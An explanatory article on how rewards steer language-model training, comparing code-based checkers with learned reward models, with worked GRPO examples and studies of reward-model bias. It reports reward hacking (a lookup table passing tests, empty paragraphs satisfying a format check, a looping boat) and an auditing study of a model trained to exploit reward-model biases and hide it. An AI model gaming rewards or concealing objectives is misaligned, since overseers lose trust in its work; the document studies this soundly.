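# Programmatic and learned rewards in AI training: how far each can be reviewed

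## How a reward steers training and what it means to review one

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces an answer, a piece of code or a sequence of actions, and some procedure scores that output with a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Developers use this method after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It has made models more helpful in conversation and, since about 2024, much better at mathematics and programming.

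Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and one complete attempt at a task, including any tool use, a rollout. Rewards come from two main sources. A learned reward model is a neural network trained, usually on human preferences between answers, to output a score. A programmatic reward comes from ordinary code with no learned parts, such as a script that compares a final answer with an answer key. A common argument for programmatic rewards is that a person can read the code line by line but can't read a neural network that way. The strength of this argument depends on what a reward does during training and what a reviewer hopes to learn by reading it.

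### The training loop

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a maths problem. The policy generates several rollouts, which differ because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the probabilities it has computed. A reward function scores every rollout. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the others less probable, and the next step begins with the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to more than five million scored rollouts, far too many for people to grade.

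The algorithm in that run was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward an attempt should expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. Each rollout gets an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / std

where r is its own reward, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely to recur and a negative one makes it less likely.

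In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a Python function fib(n) returning the nth Fibonacci number. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if its function passes all three tests, returning 0 for fib(0), 1 for fib(1) and 55 for fib(10). Any other rollout gets 0.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

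Suppose that one of the passing rollouts computes Fibonacci numbers, while the other contains a table of the three values in the tests and returns nonsense for every other n. The table is a false positive, a wrong output that earns the reward. It gets the same advantage as the real solution, +1.73, because the formula uses only the rewards. It also lowers the real solution's advantage. If the table had failed the tests, the real solution would have been the only success in its group, with an advantage of +2.65, and the table would have had −0.38. A correct function that wrongly failed the tests, a false negative, would get the same −0.58 as a program that crashes.

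| Rewarded rollouts out of eight | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each unrewarded rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, whether or not they deserve the reward. Part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, a step that not everyone keeps. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one proposal removes the division because it distorts the weight of very easy and very hard questions, though removing it gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25, and the false positive would still get the same advantage as the real solution.

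The advantage also applies to a rollout as a whole. According to *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), every token in a response carries the same value when rewards are 0 and 1, so a mistaken step on the way to a rewarded answer gets the same multiplier as the sound steps. Tokens with equal advantages can still change in probability by different amounts. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, which gives each token of a short rollout, as a lookup table can be, a larger share than each token of a long one. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, whether or not the reward was deserved.

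In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. DeepSeek's researchers had already seen this problem when they introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. They wrote that training methods "fully trust" the reward signal, and pointed out that about a fifth of the labels were wrong even in a dataset that trained annotators had carefully prepared.

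### Learned and programmatic rewards

The training loop is the same for both kinds of reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes reward models, which are learned functions that predict a score for human preference or task quality, from rule-based functions such as correctness checks and format constraints. Both are usually used to give an outcome reward, a single number at the end of a response that may be thousands of tokens long.

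Programmatic and learned rewards differ in the kind of judgment they can make. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost with a request for the sum of all primes below 20. An explanation can be more or less clear, complete and helpful, and it can't be graded against an answer key, so developers train a network to imitate people's judgments. The primes add up to 77, so a short pattern-matching rule can extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77, however the model arrived at it.

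Researchers call the second kind a verifiable reward, and they call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program that decides the reward is called the checker. Some rewards fit neither description neatly. For example, a model grader is a language model that scores outputs, often against written criteria. A reviewer can read those criteria but not the network that applies them.

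### The turn to verifiable rewards

At the start of 2024, programmatic rewards were still less common than learned ones. *DeepSeekMath* describes the reward function in reinforcement learning as usually a neural reward model, and DeepSeek first ran GRPO with one, on about 144,000 maths questions. That model was trained on labels set by a rule, which recorded whether each answer was correct. In DeepSeek's comparison, GRPO with the learned scores did better than a method that reinforced all correct answers equally. But that method also did not penalise wrong answers, so the comparison does not establish that the learned scores were the better signal.

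*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, scored responses with a verification function instead of a network and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The function returns 10 if a response is correct and 0 otherwise. The recipe used it with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts covering school maths, competition maths, and instructions with a constraint that code can check, such as a required keyword. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, with smaller gains on the other two kinds of task. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K.

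The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the checker's verdict. Using the checker alone gave better results on GSM8K and less noisy results elsewhere. A reward model was still useful, though, because PPO's second network worked best when it started as a copy of one.

Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call verifiable rewards "ground truth" rewards. They chose "verifiable" because a unit test can check a program even when many different programs would be correct and there is no single true answer.

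DeepSeek-R1 followed two months later. DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, on the sum of two equally weighted rule-based rewards. An accuracy reward compared maths answers with a reference or ran code against test cases, and a format reward checked that the model had placed its reasoning between the required tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

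DeepSeek used programs instead of neural reward models to reward reasoning tasks, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. DeepSeek had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that a policy finds ways to earn reward without doing what the designer intended. These models also take a great deal of computing to retrain, and they complicate the training pipeline. DeepSeek does not list a person's ability to read a rule as a reason, so its explanation leaves open whether programs are also easier to review.

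DeepSeek still used reward models, because rules could not score writing or open conversation. The finished R1 learned partly from a helpfulness model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and a safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences for the helpfulness model by judging each pair four times. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. In one plot, the helpfulness reward rises while the policy's results on competitive programming problems fall. That plot is about a general helpfulness model, so it supports the decision about reasoning tasks only indirectly.

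Other AI developers followed the example of R1 and OpenAI's o1, which was released in preview in September 2024. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 and notes that these models are still trained extensively on human preferences. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi described RLVR as a main method for improving reasoning, one that developers were extending to medicine, science and open-ended writing. In those fields, the checker is often a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria.

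### Four questions about a reward

"Can it be reviewed?" runs together several questions that can have different answers for the same reward:

1. Can a person read what the reward pays for?
2. Does the code carry out its own rule without errors?
3. Does the rule match what the designer wants from the model?
4. Does knowing the rule tell a reviewer what the policy will learn?

The three tests for the Fibonacci task fit on three lines, and anyone who programs can see what they require. A learned reward model has no such lines to read, so a reviewer has to infer what it favours, including any biases, from the scores it gives. Programmatic rewards can also have too many tests for most people to read in full, even if each test is readable in principle. For example, DeepSeek gathered 7,655 competition problems whose original test cases were not public, had a language model write code to generate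 new ones, and filtered the results against submissions already known to be right or wrong.

Checking whether code carries out its rule is ordinary debugging. For example, a checker meant to accept any correct answer may compare strings, and so reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Reading the code can reveal such a fault, but running the checker on chosen inputs is often faster. Gupta and Joshi locate errors at four points: the reference answers, the extraction of an answer from the response, the checker or test suite, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its environment. A reviewer who reads only the scoring code can miss a wrong answer key, or a file permission that lets the policy overwrite the tests.

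A program without bugs may still reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the checker emits, and note that the designer must also choose what to intend. For example, a correct answer of 77 reached by luck is a false positive if the reasoning matters, but not if only the final answer does. Lambert and colleagues found a gap between intended and emitted reward in their checks on whether a model followed instructions. When they loosened the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, it satisfied the checks with text that had no meaningful content. In one of their sample conversations, the user asks how long a pen is and wants the answer in five paragraphs separated by dividers. The model replies with only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", which code that only counts paragraphs cannot distinguish from a useful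 answer.

Prediction is the hardest of the four because GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the rollouts. If the policy never writes a lookup table, the gap in the Fibonacci tests has no effect on it. If one attempt in eight is a lookup table, training reinforces it as strongly as the real solution, and the policy will probably write more of them. The tests are identical in both cases. What the policy learns also depends on its existing behavior, the mix of tasks and the algorithm's settings, none of which appear in the checker.

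### The boat race

A well-known case from before the era of language models shows how these answers can differ. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

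The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

What this reward measured can be stated in one sentence, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the game miscounted. The fault was that the score did not match the aim. A sceptical reader could have spotted the mismatch in the written rule, which does not mention the finish line. But an imperfect score is often good enough, as OpenAI acknowledged, and the rule alone does not reveal that this one would fail. A reviewer would have needed to know where the targets stood, how soon they came back and how tightly a boat could turn, and then to have thought of the loop that the agent found through training.

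DeepMind (2020) later gave a more technical reading, in which the points for targets are a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that every position has a value and the agent is rewarded only for the change in value as it moves. A boat that circles back to its starting point would then get no net reward for the trip. A reviewer who knew this result could have tested the score against it before any training and seen that loops might raise the score, but the test would not have shown whether an agent would find such a loop.

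As remedies, Clark and Amodei suggested that agents imitate human players, learn from people's evaluations, or infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. All of these replace a readable score with something learned, the opposite of DeepSeek's choice eight years later. They also warned that if neural networks helped to work out the reward, it could have "unnatural" regions where the reward is high but serves no reasonable goal.

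## What can be found out about a learned reward model

After the boat race, Clark and Amodei suggested learning from people's evaluations. Developers usually do this by showing people a prompt with two responses, asking which is better, and training a network to give the chosen response a higher score. The network contains no written rule, but a reviewer can still study the choices, the instructions the labellers followed, the scores the network gives to particular texts, and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a score.

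### From human choices to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, replacing the final layer, which computes token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes that layer as

r = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers that the network has computed by the end of the text (4,096 of them in one widely used model), w is a learned list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant.

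The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these scores to human choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people really made become more probable. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss to minimise is

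L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes strongly to raise its score relative to the other response's.

The training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 points to every score would not change the loss, so a single score has no meaning by itself, unlike the 1 or 0 of a test suite. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the same prompt and the same set of one-token answers. The average score was −30.4 in one model and +16.6 in another.

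In GRPO, a small difference between continuous scores can also have as much effect as the difference between a pass and a fail. Suppose eight rollouts are equally good, but two contain a turn of phrase that adds 0.05 to the score. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, those two get the same advantage as the two passing attempts in the Fibonacci example, and the other six get the same advantage as the failures. Real rollouts differ in other ways too, which dilutes the effect, but a reviewer still can't dismiss a bias just because it changes the score only slightly.

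### The preference data and the labelling instructions

The preference data are the closest thing a reward model has to a source text. A reviewer can read the pairs, look for wrong labels and see which kinds of request are missing. This review is difficult because a few pairs can have a large effect on the reward model.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then reversed the labels of the roughly 510 pairs (0.5%) with the strongest contrast between safe and unsafe behaviour. The 1-billion-parameter model's safety score on RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, fell from 92.3 to 83.1. Its score for ordinary chat hardly moved. Reversing the same number of labels at random did no damage. A reviewer who read 100 random pairs would have about a 60%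 chance of seeing none of the reversed ones, and could not detect the problem from the chat score.

Labelling instructions state what the developer asked for. According to Christian and colleagues, developers write these guidelines and crowdworkers interpret them, so the developer's intention passes through two groups of people before it shapes the data. The form of the question may matter too. Raters normally pick the better response, not the worse one, and in the ten reward models the scores of good answers were more spread out than those of bad answers. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking for the better response may contribute to this difference and so leave reward models less able to tell bad from very bad, but they did not test this by changing the question.

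The instructions given to labellers also don't reveal whose preferences the network ends up with. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the percentages matched the groups' answers depended mostly on the model. The ranking of the groups by closeness varied much less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Developers are unlikely to have asked labellers for this, so a reviewer would have to test the model to find it.

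### Scores on chosen inputs

A reviewer with access to a learned reward model can test it without having to interpret its network. They can score any text, change one thing in it and score it again.

Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 such answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. One small model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", "felicity" and "wonder". It gave its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes, but also to "pathologist" and a word for Black people.

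The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with human judgments from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two reward models. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Users ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suggest that training against harmful text may have lowered the scores of groups whose names often appear in such text. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but neither fact explains such a large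 gap very well.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. On a version of the prompt about the "best" thing, this held in all ten models, but it remained significant in only two after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. On a version about the "worst" thing, it remained significant in eight. Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the underlying language model, which learned word frequencies during pretraining. The choice of base model also helped explain differences in the rankings, even after they accounted for benchmark results. A reviewer could therefore read every preference pair and still miss a bias that came from the base model.

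An exhaustive search was possible only because the answers were one token long. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 16 billion possible two-token answers. For responses of normal length, a reviewer has to decide in advance what to look for. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with five reward models, one of which led a public ranking at the time.

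- **Length.** They took school-maths questions and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477. An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, did worse, because they now penalised long answers even when the short alternative was wrong.
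- **Overconfidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave higher scores to the one without the hedge.
- **Order.** Moving the correct option among positions A to D changed the results by between 2% and 28%.
- **Sycophancy.** The researchers kept only questions on which a model gave the correct answer its highest score, and then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models now favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
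- **Style.** Rewards correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how typical a response was of one particular language model's writing. For some pairs of reward model and language model the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

These results partly answer the objection that learned reward models are opaque, since the tests found specific faults and measured them. They also show why a finding about one reward model can't replace a test of another. A reviewer who had read that reward models give long answers higher scores would have looked for the wrong fault in the newer ones. Most of Fein and colleagues' tests used questions with known answers, which are the tasks where developers least need a learned reward. They did not train policies on the five models, so the study does not show how much of each bias a policy would pick up.

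Training is also a harsher test than any fixed set of inputs, because the policy keeps producing new texts. The reward model's score can keep rising while the quality it stands for stops improving or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Work by Gao and colleagues in 2022 made the problem well known, and DeepSeek's plot of rising helpfulness rewards and falling programming results is a later example. High accuracy on a benchmark of existing responses therefore gives limited assurance about the responses a policy will produce.

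### Inside the network

Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, uses the simple final layer to split the reward into contributions from each component of the network. Each layer adds something to h, so the reward is exactly the sum of these contributions plus a constant. In the two reward models that Nadaf examined, most of the reward came from the last few layers.

Nadaf then tested these contributions with activation patching, which replaces one component's activations on the better response with its activations on the worse one, reruns the rest of the network and records how much the reward changes. The average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so the components that contributed most were generally not the ones whose replacement mattered most. In one example, the last layer made the largest contribution,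 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing part of the first layer changed the reward by 30 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can make up for a missing late component, whereas the rest of the network depends on the early ones.

In a script that adds a point for each passed test, deleting a test removes exactly that point. The experiment suggests that removing a component of a reward model does not simply remove its contribution, even though the sum is exact. But the experiment used only three pairs of responses per model, and patching every component for one pair took about half an hour. The library's ready-made bias tests are even smaller. On two pairs of responses, they indicated that both models strongly penalise sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested different models with far more examples and found sycophancy in all of them. Two pairs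 are too few to show whether the difference comes from the models or the tests.

In SAFER, Shi and colleagues interpret a reward model's activations by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few "features" out of a large set, here 16,384. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can name. They ranked the features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate how closely the top ones related to safety, and kept 32. They used these features to choose the pairs in the label-reversal experiment. When they instead used them to repair the data by removing the 4% of pairs with the worst scores, the small model's safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2.

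The features can therefore be used to locate influential data, but their names should be treated with some caution. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but the researchers measured more activity in the chosen, safer responses. The feature may respond to harmful subjects in general, even when a response refuses to discuss them.

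Fein and colleagues used activations to reduce biases. They took the difference between the average activations for padded and concise answers as a "length" direction, then removed that direction from the activations before the final layer. In the oldest model, the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the hedging bias and, in some models, the order bias. Sycophancy was harder to correct, because removing the direction for agreement with the user also reduced agreement with users who were right. This suggests that the network had no separate signal for flattery that a reviewer could remove.

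A third approach is to explain the scores in words. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to read two responses and name behaviours that might explain why one scored higher, such as restating the user's situation or using more polished language. To test each explanation, they had another model add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it. They then trained the explainer on the explanations that passed both tests.

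Passing both is the most direct check available, and on new responses between 38% and 48% of its explanations did so, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. A judge given the explanations could guess which response had scored higher with 82% to 92% accuracy, so an explanation can help predict the ranking without naming something that changes the score. Some failures may come from the editing, since it is hard to make a response more polished without changing anything else.

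He and colleagues also used the method to find six suspicious tendencies in one reward model, including rewarding padding and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. Retraining on examples that countered such tendencies raised the model's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on identifying the tendencies.

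### Reward models that write out their reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of two responses before it gives a verdict. Such a model can also compare an answer with a key or score it against a rubric. A reviewer can read the assessment, which seems to remove the main objection to learned rewards, provided that the stated reasons are the ones that determine the verdict.

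Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons 19 models wrote for their verdicts with those of human experts. They broke each expert's explanation into separate points and measured what share appeared among a model's five main reasons. The best models matched about 40% of the points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini reached the correct verdict about equally often, but o3-mini's share of matched points was almost 50% lower.

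In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The expert preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, but also noted that B had dropped a required idea. o3's explanation matched three of these four points. o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were that B's heading described the ads as under 100 characters, that B used emoji and that B labelled each option, none of which matched the expert's points. A policy trained on such verdicts could earn reward by including the heading, regardless of how long the ads were.

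Training the reward model on verdicts alone lowered the share of its reasons that matched an expert's. Wang and colleagues then rewarded the model only when its verdict was correct, and in proportion to how well its reasons matched the expert's. The share ended at 37%, compared with 25% under the ordinary method.

Other researchers have built similar checks. *R-Align* (2026) prompts a second model to check whether the reward model's explanation captures the expert's decisive reasons, and to treat a mismatch as a sign that the verdict may have been a lucky guess. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether an explanation is valid and consistent with the verdict, without comparing it to an expert's explanation.

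These tests measure whether a model's reasons are good, not whether they are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model reached its verdict. A model could do well on Wang and colleagues' measure by listing all of an expert's reasons, even if it reached its verdict because one response was longer. Conversely, o3-mini's poor reasons may have been a faithful account of how it chose. To test faithfulness, a reviewer would have to change the feature that the text mentions and see whether the verdict changes. He and colleagues ran a similar test on models that output only a number, and the pass rates are a reason not to assume the result.

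Researchers at OpenAI have tried to describe an existing reward model in words. Their method, ARGO, trains a language model to write a rubric. A separate judge model applies the rubric to pairs of responses, and the language model earns a reward when the judge's preferences match the reward model's. The rubric is a readable approximation of the reward model, and its accuracy is known only for the kinds of response on which somebody has compared the two. A policy could still exploit the reward model where the two differ.

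### The auditing game

Sometimes a reviewer has to work backwards from the trained policy. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise in which researchers at Anthropic tested how well this works. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams that knew nothing about the objective tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

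The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. The researchers invented 52 biases, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and Python code with an unusual naming style, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles and papers that reported these biases as discoveries. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them, using example responses and a simulated reward model with those biases, and trained it not to admit what it was doing.

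The model went on to exploit the other five. It also acted on new biases described in a news article in the prompt. The model had learned a more general tendency to seek high scores from reward models, so a reviewer with a perfect description of the reward would have known about 47 behaviours and had no reason to expect the rest.

The teams had about three days. To succeed, they had to identify more than 90% of the 52 biases and explain why the model ended its poems with verses about the poem itself, which was one of the five untrained biases.

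| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | A sparse-autoencoder feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Odd behaviours, then a feature of the same kind | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompts that drew out terms such as "reward model", then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
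| 4 | Conversation with the model through an API | Not found | more than 70 |

All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01% of a sample of 4.5 million training texts, or about 450. Team 3, which never used the weights, first found them by searching for a fictional name that the synthetic texts repeated. Slightly later, it wrote the opening words of the model's private notes, let the model continue, and noticed mentions of reward models and of an invented Oxford study. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search by meaning could have found the documents that Team 1 found with its sparse autoencoder.

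So access to the training data looks more important than access to the network's internals. Team 4 noticed strange behaviours, but identified fewer than 15% of them and could not rule out that somebody had trained each one directly. The comparison is imperfect because Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and the teams differed in size and experience. The game was also unusually easy for anyone with the data, because the documents stated the biases outright. A real reward model's biases would usually be spread over thousands of preference choices and not stated in any of them.

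### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case with no such documents to find. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

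Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Under this option, the model was instructed to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

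The instructions accounted for some playfulness but not for its growth from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compare their scores with those of outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The comparison held the task constant but not the rest of the response, so the outputs with these words may also have been more playful in other ways. Scoring the same outputs with only the word removed, in the manner of RewardExplainer, would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of other playfulness.

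OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal" and doesn't specify whether it came from a learned reward model, a model grader with a written rubric or something else. A model probably made the judgment, since it is hard to see how ordinary code could score a nerdy style. The case is good evidence that a reward can favour something its designers never intended or noticed. It can't show that readable criteria would have prevented this, because the reward may have had some.

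The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of goblins rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs contained the words, so later rollouts contained more of them. Some of those rollouts then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

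The decisive comparison needed only rollouts and their scores, which are available from the start of training, but OpenAI had no reason to sort them by those two words. No benchmark result had fallen and no training measurement had jumped. In November the company had counted words but, by its own account, had not traced them to a reward. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to limit the mentions.

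## Answer checkers and proof checkers

The reward for a maths answer usually comes from a short program called an answer checker, so a reviewer can start by reading the program. OpenAI, by contrast, had to work out what its personality reward favoured from its scores. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, normalises it by removing differences that don't matter, such as spaces, and compares the result with the answer key.

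### A checker in ten lines

```
function reward(response, key):
    found = every integer, decimal or fraction in response
    if found is empty:
        return 0
    answer = last item in found          # extract
    answer = answer without spaces       # normalise
    key = key without spaces
    if answer == key:                    # compare as text
        return 1
    return 0
```

Suppose a question asks for a probability and the key is "1/2".

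| Response | Extracted answer | Reward | Is the response right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The probability is 1/2." | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| "The probability is 0.5." | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| "It looks like 1/2, but one coin is biased, so the answer is 1/3." | 1/3 | 0 | No |
| "The answer is 1/2. I checked it in 2 ways." | 2 | 0 | Yes |

A reader who notices that the program compares two pieces of text can predict that "0.5" will fail. The third response names the right number but concludes with another, and the checker correctly rejects it because it takes the last number as the answer. If the checker searched the whole response for the key instead, it would reward this response, and a policy could earn the reward by listing every plausible number. But taking the last number also means that the fourth response, which is right, gets no reward because of a remark after the answer.

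The code also shows that the working doesn't count. Reading it won't reveal how often the policy will write decimals or add a closing remark. Nor can a reader confirm from the code that 1/2 is the right answer, because the answer key is in a data file. A reader may also overlook some ways of writing an answer. For example, the program would extract 50 from "50%" and nothing from "one half".

Many developers ask the policy to put its final answer in a marked box, which makes the answer easier to extract. But Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

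An obvious repair for "0.5" is to convert both answers to numbers and allow for rounding:

|answer − key| ≤ 0.0001 × |key|

A checker that allows a numerical tolerance accepts 0.5 for 1/2, but it can also accept 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found this fault in one of four checker configurations. That configuration rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate on these answers was 16%, which does not show the threshold. A reviewer reading the tolerance could find the fault only by considering how it applies to large whole numbers.

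### Right answers that earn nothing

The answers that ordinary checkers accept are rarely wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on a reasoning model's answers to questions from four maths datasets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and two human annotators agreed closely with those verdicts on a sample. At least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were right (its precision), but the checkers accepted between 78% and 95% of the right answers (their recall). On a dataset of general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

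In one case the answer key was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the key was π/4 and the model answered 45°. A programmer could add a rule to convert degrees to radians, but the next question may need one to convert hours to minutes.

The checkers' recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers take more complicated forms. A checker that worked well at review may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

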